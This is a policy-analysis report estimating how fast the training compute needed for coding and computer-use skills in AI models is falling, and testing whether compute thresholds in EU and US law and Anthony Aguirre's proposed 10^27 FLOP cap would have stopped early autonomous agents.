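Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B clearly reach the 50% level on SWE-bench Verified, and would do so even if fifteen points were taken off their scores for favourable scaffolds and copied answers. Whether they reach a one-hour time horizon is unknown. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has ten times as many active parameters, had a reported score of 71.3% on the same benchmark and a time horizon of a little under an hour. The small models could have a similar horizon, but their weaker results on long tasks suggest a shorter one.

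Their hacking abilities are even less clear. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next to write secure code and repair vulnerabilities, and mentions exploiting vulnerabilities as something to explore in future models. The team doesn't report testing whether the current model can break into a network.

### Computer use below 10^25 FLOP

The dense models also allow an estimate of training compute for computer use, which was unavailable for the first systems to complete half of OSWorld. Qwen3.6-27B scored 63.9% on OSWorld-Verified in April 2026, slightly above the 61.4% Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven months earlier. Based on the Qwen model's known size and a plausible number of training tokens, its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP unless Alibaba used more than 62 trillion tokens.

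Four months later, Qwen3.8-27B reached 84.3%. Qwen's model card compares this with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 but gives no testing conditions for either score. It also lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 61.7% for Qwen3.8-27B and 53.4% for Opus 4.6. That comparison is unreliable because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model but used Anthropic's published score for Opus. Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 53.5% on corrected tasks, is a fairer comparison.

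The 20-point rise on OSWorld between two models of the same size could have come from a new pretraining run or from further training of the old model. Qwen says only that the new model has the Qwen3.5 generation's architecture. If Qwen reused the old base, most of the compute went into a model that could already use a computer fairly well, and a comparatively small amount of further training made it good at the task. The DeepSWE score also rose from 13.3% to 42.2%, while scores on graduate-level science questions rose by less than two points, which suggests better agentic training more than broader general knowledge.

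Meta released a similar model, Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters on 10 August 2026. It scored 65.9% on OSWorld-Verified and 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro in Qwen's tests. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* advises caution because Alibaba is reporting a competitor's scores. The scores could understate the model's ability, but they still suggest that more than one company can make a model of this size that is useful for computer use. Muse Glimmer's training compute can't be estimated properly without a token count or the number of active parameters.

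None of this shows that a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP can use a computer well. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can interpret images, but Alibaba's announcement of it gives no OSWorld score, and Qwen3-Coder-Next can't process screenshots. A newer sparse model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, might provide that evidence. According to Nvidia, it is a preview of Alibaba's next architecture, accepts images and uses 6 billion parameters per token. Training it on 15 to 36 trillion tokens would take between 5.4 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it could be above or below 10^24 FLOP.

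## How fast the compute needed for a fixed level of skill falls

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first model behind an agent that solved half of SWE-bench Verified, took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's imputed estimate. Some 16 months later, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored higher with 3 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Catch-up progress is the factor by which the minimum training compute needed to match an existing level of skill falls each year. Serious estimates of this factor include both 3 and 60. A tenfold fall takes about two years at a factor of 3 and less than seven months at 60.

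Progress at the frontier is how much new methods and better data improve the most capable models for a given amount of compute. Measuring it directly would require training a huge model with old methods, which hardly anyone pays for, so researchers extrapolate from small models. Catch-up progress is a different quantity and can be measured using only release dates, scores and compute estimates.

Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the skill is attainable and can learn from the leading model's output. The catch-up rate is therefore the relevant one for a cap on something models can already do. For a skill no model has yet, the rate at the frontier is a better guide.

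### Estimates from under 2 to 60 times a year

The first well-known measurement was for image classification. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The usual figure for language models, 3 times a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next token of standard texts. Leaving out a constant, their model of the prediction error is

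error = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β.

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, t is the year, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Better methods have the same effect as increasing N at the yearly rate a and D at the yearly rate b. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed error falls at the rate a + b. The fit implies that it halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or falls by a factor of 2.7 each year (1.8 to 6.3).

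This covers only pretraining. It also doesn't directly measure skill at fixing software, since the models only had to predict text. The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, measures something more relevant to a compute cap. Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. Scher then fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, which gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

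The median yearly fall in compute across levels is 16-fold. A mean weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most is 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60 in the title. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on older studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Two of Alibaba's models show the kind of change behind these numbers. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Scher's calculation. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with 7.8 × 10^23. That is an 11-fold fall, equivalent to about 47-fold a year.

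In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho raised his estimate of progress to around 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says this guess might change from day to day. He had earlier tried a version of the line-drawing method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gave a median of about 10 times a year, with results from 2 to 400. That paper calls the estimate "quite unreliable". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 times a year from a model of METR's time horizons.

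| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | METR's time horizons | 3.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Later models that match earlier ones | 10 (2 to 400) |
| MIRI | Index scores, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60; overall view 20 (2 to 200) |
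| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10 (2 to 50) |

The lower figures come mostly from older data and from pretraining, so they are poor guides to how quickly a cap loses its effect, but policy documents still cite them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a factor of 3 to 60.

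*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of 3.22 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. It treats the match with the pretraining rate as agreement between two measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence, because running costs fall mainly when developers distill ever better large models into small ones. That seems right, so prices falling by a factor of about 3 a year don't refute a faster fall in the compute needed for training.

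### The dispute over MIRI's figure

Scher's lines run through between two and eight models each, and their slopes differ enormously.

| Score level | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 |

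The line at level 45 implies that compute requirements fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, which is implausible. It starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with more compute than any earlier model in Epoch's data, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with perhaps a tenth as much. Scher gave levels 50 and above no weight in the mean but kept level 45. Removing level 45 lowers the weighted mean from 57 to about 25 but hardly changes the median, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

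Ho's essay compares GPT-5 with Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier. GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. This gap reflects the different quality of the two companies' methods that summer. Treating it as a monthly rate of progress would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

A commenter on Scher's post argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, which made the models easy to catch up with. When Scher removed both models, the weighted mean fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter then withdrew the claim that these models were the main cause.

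Scher also refitted each line with one model removed at a time. The results support the overall finding better than they support any single slope. At level 40, the compute needed falls by between 8.5 and about 17,000 times a year, depending on which model is removed, and at level 10 by between 1.15 and ten million times. Most of the lines still show a fall of at least 8 times a year whichever model is removed.

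Other faults in the data are harder to remove. The method always picks the lowest compute figure, so it tends to pick entries that are wrongly low. An early version gave a fall of 200 times a year until Scher corrected a few database entries. GPT-4 is the starting point for the four lowest levels, but weaker models without a compute estimate had probably reached some of them earlier. This makes the fall look too steep. Many closed models are also missing because they have no compute estimate. OpenAI's o1, for example, might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute.

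Tuning to benchmarks probably makes the estimates too high as well. In 2025 developers trained models for the kinds of test in the index, which they mostly hadn't done in 2023, so part of the measured fall may not carry over to other work. Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, has a similar effect.

The critic objects that a reasoning model can save the developer training compute but leave the user to pay for more inference. Scher counts this as real progress because using a model costs little compared with what a determined attacker could afford. Scher cites a study in which a working cyberattack cost about $24.

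The Qwen pair shows that more text doesn't always mean more compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. But it uses about 3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion, so by the usual rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, it needed only about a third as much inference compute. It still cost roughly ten times as much to run at the prices Scher found.

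By the end of the exchange, the two sides were close to agreement. The critic still thought the method overstated catch-up progress but agreed that a rate of 3x a year was too low.

### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. To test their views, Scher and the critic each forecast the least training compute that a model scoring 65 would need a year later. Scher's central forecast was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic's was 3 × 10^23, with an interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

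The date has passed, but the forecast can't be scored as written because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 32 on version 4.1.1 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*, but 19 on version 4.3 in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*. A score of 65 on the 2025 version has no fixed equivalent on either newer version.

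Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is nevertheless the most obvious candidate. Its training compute, estimated at 2.7 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from an assumed number of training tokens, falls within both intervals. If it matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the index, the compute needed fell 6- to 14-fold in about seven months, and both forecasters were roughly right. Checking this would require scores for both models on the same version of the index.

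The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that a stronger Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52 on the index, one point behind DeepSeek's much larger V4 Pro. But training it probably took about as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so its score isn't evidence that the compute needed for a given level of skill has fallen.

### Gains that grow with scale

The rate that Ho and colleagues found, extrapolated over about nine years, implies a 22,000-fold gain from better methods by 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements produced it.

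Researchers removed modern components from a small language model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the model's basic design, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to 76, which left a gap of about 290-fold.

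Larger experiments closed much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the standard design before it. To reach an easy level of text prediction, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a harder level it needed 29 times as much. So the compute-equivalent gain, written here as f, depends on the size of the training run:

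new method with C / f(C) FLOP = old method with C FLOP.

Here f(C) rises with C, so a large laboratory gains more than a small one. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical for a notable model of 2023, the switch to the Transformer cuts the compute needed by an extrapolated factor of 352. A corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the improvements that don't depend on scale contribute 2.6. Together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. The Transformer and the corrected rule account for 88% of this reduction on a logarithmic scale.

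On this account, a couple of inventions whose benefits grew with the size of training runs explain much of what looked like a stream of inventions. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays at a constant factor of 2, which means no progress.

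There is little evidence for this at the sizes that matter here. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. Ho's essay quotes a total gain above 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, so the result is sensitive to the fitted slopes and to where the extrapolation ends. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the finding by calling it conclusive.

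Gains that grow with scale also don't explain how small coding agents caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Transformer and the corrected scaling rule had been public for years by 2024, so Anthropic had presumably used both for that model. The models that later matched it used less compute, and such gains should be smaller with less compute. Something else must have improved. Larger runs may still matter for finding new methods, though, so a cap might slow this progress.

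### Better data

The most likely cause is better training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from a huge amount of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a student whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. He admits he presents no detailed evidence, and suggests training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute to test the idea.

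Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of these with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, replacing the 2019 text with the newest raised scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and replacing the 2019 design with the newest raised them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

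Together, the two gains came to 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold they would give if they simply multiplied. The annual rate is also far below every recent estimate of overall progress. The experiment left out post-training, synthetic data and examples written by experts, the kinds of data that AI companies now spend the most effort on. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

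*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view from a cost comparison. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips and 8 to better data. Only the methods and the data reduce the number of FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 times a year. Hernandez and Brown found the same rate for images. The breakdown is a guess by someone who claims no expertise in training language models, so it shows only that a slow rate is compatible with the facts.

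Distillation can produce much larger drops in the compute needed, since the usual count leaves out the teacher's training. Ho's essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. Ho isn't sure that data explains everything, because some studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found fast progress.

There is a strong case that training data helped reduce the compute needed for coding agents, because Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu made so much practice material for the skill that SWE-bench Verified measures. A general estimate, such as a threefold fall in compute each year, would miss most of that material's effect if it came from models that only predicted text.

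### The series for coding agents

The cases in this reference allow a separate estimate for one level of skill, half of SWE-bench Verified. If one model takes C₁ FLOP and another reaches the same level m months later with C₂, the yearly fall is

(C₁ / C₂)^(12 / m).

The series starts with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's figure for gpt-oss-120b, released nine and a half months later, is 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a 7.2-fold fall, or about 12-fold a year (7.2^(12/9.5)). The lowest estimate for Qwen3-Coder-Next, released in early 2026, is 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming it came out 16 months after the Claude model, the fall is 133-fold, or about 39-fold a year (133^(12/16)).

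| Later model | Training compute (FLOP) | Months after October 2024 | Total fall | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9 | 23 | 64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10^24 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 × 10^23 at 50% utilisation | 9.5 | 90 | 290 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 2.7 × 10^23 | 16 | 133 | 39 |

Strictly, catch-up progress is measured by the least compute known at each date, so gpt-oss-20b should set the rate for August 2025. By that measure, nearly all of the fall happened in nine and a half months and almost none in the next half-year. Scher's lines have the same weakness. DeepSeek-R1 shows it more clearly. It equalled Claude's developer-reported score three months later with about a tenth of the compute, which implies a fall of over 12,000 times a year. Comparisons between models released close together mostly show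 how much developers differ.

The estimate of Claude's training compute, the starting point, is also weak. If Claude took 10^25 FLOP, the compute needed fell by a factor of 15 a year between Claude and Qwen3-Coder-Next. If it took 5 × 10^25, the factor is about 50. Raising the estimate for Qwen3-Coder-Next from 2.7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP lowers the central estimate of the yearly factor from 39 to 19. Adding the training compute of its teacher model lowers it to about 8.

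Comparing two of Alibaba's coding models avoids the guess about Claude. Qwen3-Coder-Next, released about seven months after Qwen3-Coder-480B, scored slightly higher with the same scaffold and took 3 to 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train instead of 1.6 × 10^24. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of skill falls by a factor of 4 to 18 a year. Alibaba used the older model to train the newer one, so this rate applies to copying an existing model, which is how a developer would catch up today.

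All of these figures come from one benchmark that developers train for. METR's time horizon is a partial check, since its tasks are more varied. Kimi K2 Thinking came close to one hour in November 2025, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it. Using Epoch's estimates of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude and 3.0 × 10^24 for Kimi's base model, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 25 per year. Accounting for Moonshot's extra training for the reasoning version and the model's slight shortfall from an hour would lower that rate. Still, the fall on METR's tasks doesn't look much slower than on SWE-bench Verified. There is no such series for computer use, because the first models to complete half of OSWorld have no reliable compute estimates.

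These few data points support a minimum rate of decline better than an exact one. Even if Claude's training compute is put at 10^25 FLOP and the teacher model's compute is counted in full, the compute needed to solve half of SWE-bench Verified fell by a factor of about 3 a year. A factor of 10 to 40 a year is more likely for a developer who can learn from existing models. We can't tell from these points whether the decline is steady or how long it will last. At a factor of 40 a year, the same skill would need only about 7 × 10^21 FLOP by early 2027, and none of the models in the series is evidence that so little would be enough.

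## Lines at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP

The compute needed to train a useful coding agent has fallen quickly since 2024, but the legal compute thresholds haven't changed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses 10^25 FLOP. California and New York use 10^26, which first appeared in a 2023 US executive order. These laws impose duties on developers but don't forbid any training run, so asking which agents a ban at each threshold would have stopped is a thought experiment. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, has proposed an actual cap at 10^27 FLOP.

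### 10^25 FLOP in the European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this standard. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros. This reasoning is based on which models were leading at the time, not on how much compute a dangerous skill takes.

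A developer has to estimate the model's total training compute before the main pretraining run starts. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. It can argue that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones, but it has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as an argument, because it considers them a way to manage a risk that still exists.

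The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists the model's autonomy and the tools it can use among the criteria. Kimi K2, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, falls below the threshold but could still come under the same duties as models above it.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros. Restricting access is the closest the law comes to a ban, but training with more than 10^25 FLOP isn't in itself a reason to restrict a model. Models on the market before August 2025, which include most of the early agents, have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General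 FAQ*.

A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have stopped GPT-4 and probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the first useful coding agent. The delay would have been short, because OpenAI's o3-mini, which Epoch AI thinks probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, solved more than half of SWE-bench Verified three months after Claude did. If o3-mini took more compute than that, the next candidate is Kimi K2, nine months after Claude. For computer use, the delay would have been about eight months, from CoAct-1 in August 2025 to Qwen3.6-27B in April 2026.

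These estimates of the delays are right only if developers of smaller models would have made the same progress without larger models to learn from, which is doubtful. But a ban would have led Anthropic and OpenAI to put their best researchers on smaller models, which could have shortened the delays.

The Act requires the Commission to change the number when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the text after the amendments of July 2026, still has 10^25. Whether the number should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it should rise, because the largest training runs now use far more compute than in 2023. The Commission doesn't regard "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, which is also an argument for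 raising the number. But a line meant to catch or ban particular skills would have to fall, because the skills that the most advanced models had in 2024 now take much less compute.

The Commission's other line, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an early draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised it because the draft's examples of models below 10^23 came from academic and nonprofit researchers, whom it didn't consider typical of the developers the Act should cover. The new number is meant to match a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, that is about 17 trillion tokens:

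10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13.

This criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a broadly competent model is general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation. Even the small coding agents of 2026 were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so a ban on training above that level would have stopped them. It would also have stopped many harmless models, since Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above that level by May 2025.

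### 10^26 FLOP in American law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set its main line at 10^26 FLOP, about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. According to EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds*, developers of models above that line had to report their training plans to the Commerce Department, share the results of safety tests and protect the models' weights. Because of the risk of biological weapons, the order set a separate line of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This line was a thousandth of the main one, which suggests that a model might gain a dangerous skill in one field with far less compute than the main line.

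President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26 FLOP. Because the order covered training plans, it may have applied to Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 during their training. In its last days in office, the Biden administration also used 10^26 FLOP to define "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that attached requirements to those models (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning, 2025). The Trump administration dropped these rules in May 2025.

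California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and imposes similar duties. Neither law bans a model based on its training compute.

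A ban at 10^26 FLOP would have stopped Grok 3 and Grok 4, probably GPT-4.5 and perhaps Claude Opus 4. None of these was the first to solve half of SWE-bench Verified, to reach a one-hour time horizon or to complete half of OSWorld. The models that were first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, all appear to have taken less than 10^26 FLOP, so a ban meant to prevent autonomous agents would have failed. This gap is acceptable in a transparency law, which is aimed at a few big companies whose best models tend to be large.

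### Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP

Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that governments should prevent companies from building AI that is smarter than people, general-purpose and autonomous. His plan includes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output of an AI system and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a system runs.

Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI*, in *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage. A prohibition needs a clear definition that inspectors can check, and Aguirre thinks compute is well suited to that. He compares AI chips to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. ASML alone builds the machines that etch the chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips, so governments could enforce a limit through a few companies.

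The chips could also enforce the limit themselves. A chip might connect only to others on an approved list, which would restrict the size of a cluster. Or it might do a licensed number of operations and then stop until a regulator renewed the licence.

In a footnote, Aguirre bases the 10^27 FLOP cap on its being more compute than any AI system had taken so far, and says a larger or smaller number might be justified once people better understand how capability grows with compute. The footnote gives no estimate of how much compute superintelligence would need. Epoch estimates that training Grok 3, released a few weeks before the essay, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cap left room for about one doubling. If the largest runs had kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as they had for a decade, they would have reached the cap in about six months.

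In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the compute count for an output includes every computation that could have changed it. That covers running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI model produced some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to a point where a human made a significant change. The count for a fine-tuned model includes the compute of its base model, and the count for a distilled model includes that of its teacher. Trial models that the developer rejected don't count.

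This rule is stricter than the others, because the Commission exempts the training of a parent model, and Casper and colleagues exempt open models that already exist. By Aguirre's count, which includes the teacher, the small agent Qwen3-Coder-Next took at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP, still hundreds of times below the cap.

Since the limit applies to outputs, when a scaffold passes work between several models, their training compute is added together. With Epoch's figures for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, and 1 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, the total for a scaffold using all three would be between 7.5 × 10^26 and 1.15 × 10^27 FLOP, so it could exceed the limit even though each model is legal alone.

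Read literally, the rule gives the same total to a tiny model that learned from web pages those three had written, if no human had edited the text much. Aguirre's examples include only teachers that a developer uses on purpose, so he probably doesn't want to ban small models for learning from the internet, but a legal version of the rule would have to make that explicit.

The speed limit equals the speed of about 100,000 H100 chips running flat out, which would take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. Ordinary agents would stay far below this limit. A model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it writes, so some 13 million copies could each write 100 tokens a second without exceeding the limit.

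Aguirre suggests that the United States begin by asking companies to pause any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it would require registration for runs above 10^25 FLOP and remote permission for clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP/s. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could show that this was safe.

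### Agents below Aguirre's cap

| If a ban had applied above | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, GPT-5, probably Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder-480B, GLM-4.5, gpt-oss-120b |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3, Grok 4, probably GPT-4.5, perhaps Claude Opus 4 | Probably Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 |
| 10^27 FLOP | No model with a published estimate | All of the above |

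A critic could conclude from the last row that the cap is useless against AI agents, and Aguirre concedes much of this. He calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool" because compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He writes that unless the limit is "quite low", it is unlikely to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to disrupt society or cause acute harm.

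But he intends the cap only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, in which AI becomes so capable that nobody can control it. For everything short of that, he proposes liability and licensing. If a system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, everyone responsible for it would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and a judge could order a company to stop dangerous training.

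Licensing would follow, with requirements that depend mostly on what a system can do. If it is strong in two of the three properties, the developer would have to register the training and get a safety case approved before release. If it is strong in all three, the developer would need approval before training starts. So allowing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2 would not count as a failure of the cap by Aguirre's own standard.

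This reply works better for licensing than for liability. Aguirre's definitions would bring capable agents under licensing however little compute they used. He gives GPT-4 as an example of strong generality and o3 of strong intelligence. A scaffold that let o3 finish long tasks alone would plausibly add strong autonomy and put the system in the strictest tier below a ban.

A developer can avoid the stricter liability rules by showing that its model is under a compute threshold "at least 10x lower" than the caps. If regulators chose the highest threshold this allows, 10^26 FLOP, the exemption would probably cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and certainly the open-weight agents. To exclude Qwen3-Coder-Next, they would need a threshold of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP or less, by Aguirre's way of counting. The threshold matters because he expects regulation to take years and wants liability to deter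 companies in the meantime.

It is also uncertain how long the cap could prevent superintelligence. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and admits that a limit wouldn't stay useful for very long if the same held for the most capable AI. At that rate, something that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^26 in two and a half years. At Ho's central estimate for language models, tenfold a year, the same drop would take one year. Letting the agency lower the cap is a sensible answer, provided the agency notices the progress in time and governments are willing to outlaw training runs that were legal the year before.

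### How many models will cross each line

Each model above a regulatory threshold adds to the regulator's work, so Kumar and Manning forecast how many there will be. They assume that total compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release. They then divide that training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the cumulative number of models, with 90% intervals.

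| Training compute above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their intervals, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those years. The method also gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, when Epoch had found 24, which is better evidence. Epoch's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is also close to theirs. Epoch's range of scenarios for 2030 is much wider, from 61 to 528 models, mainly because nobody knows how much companies will invest.

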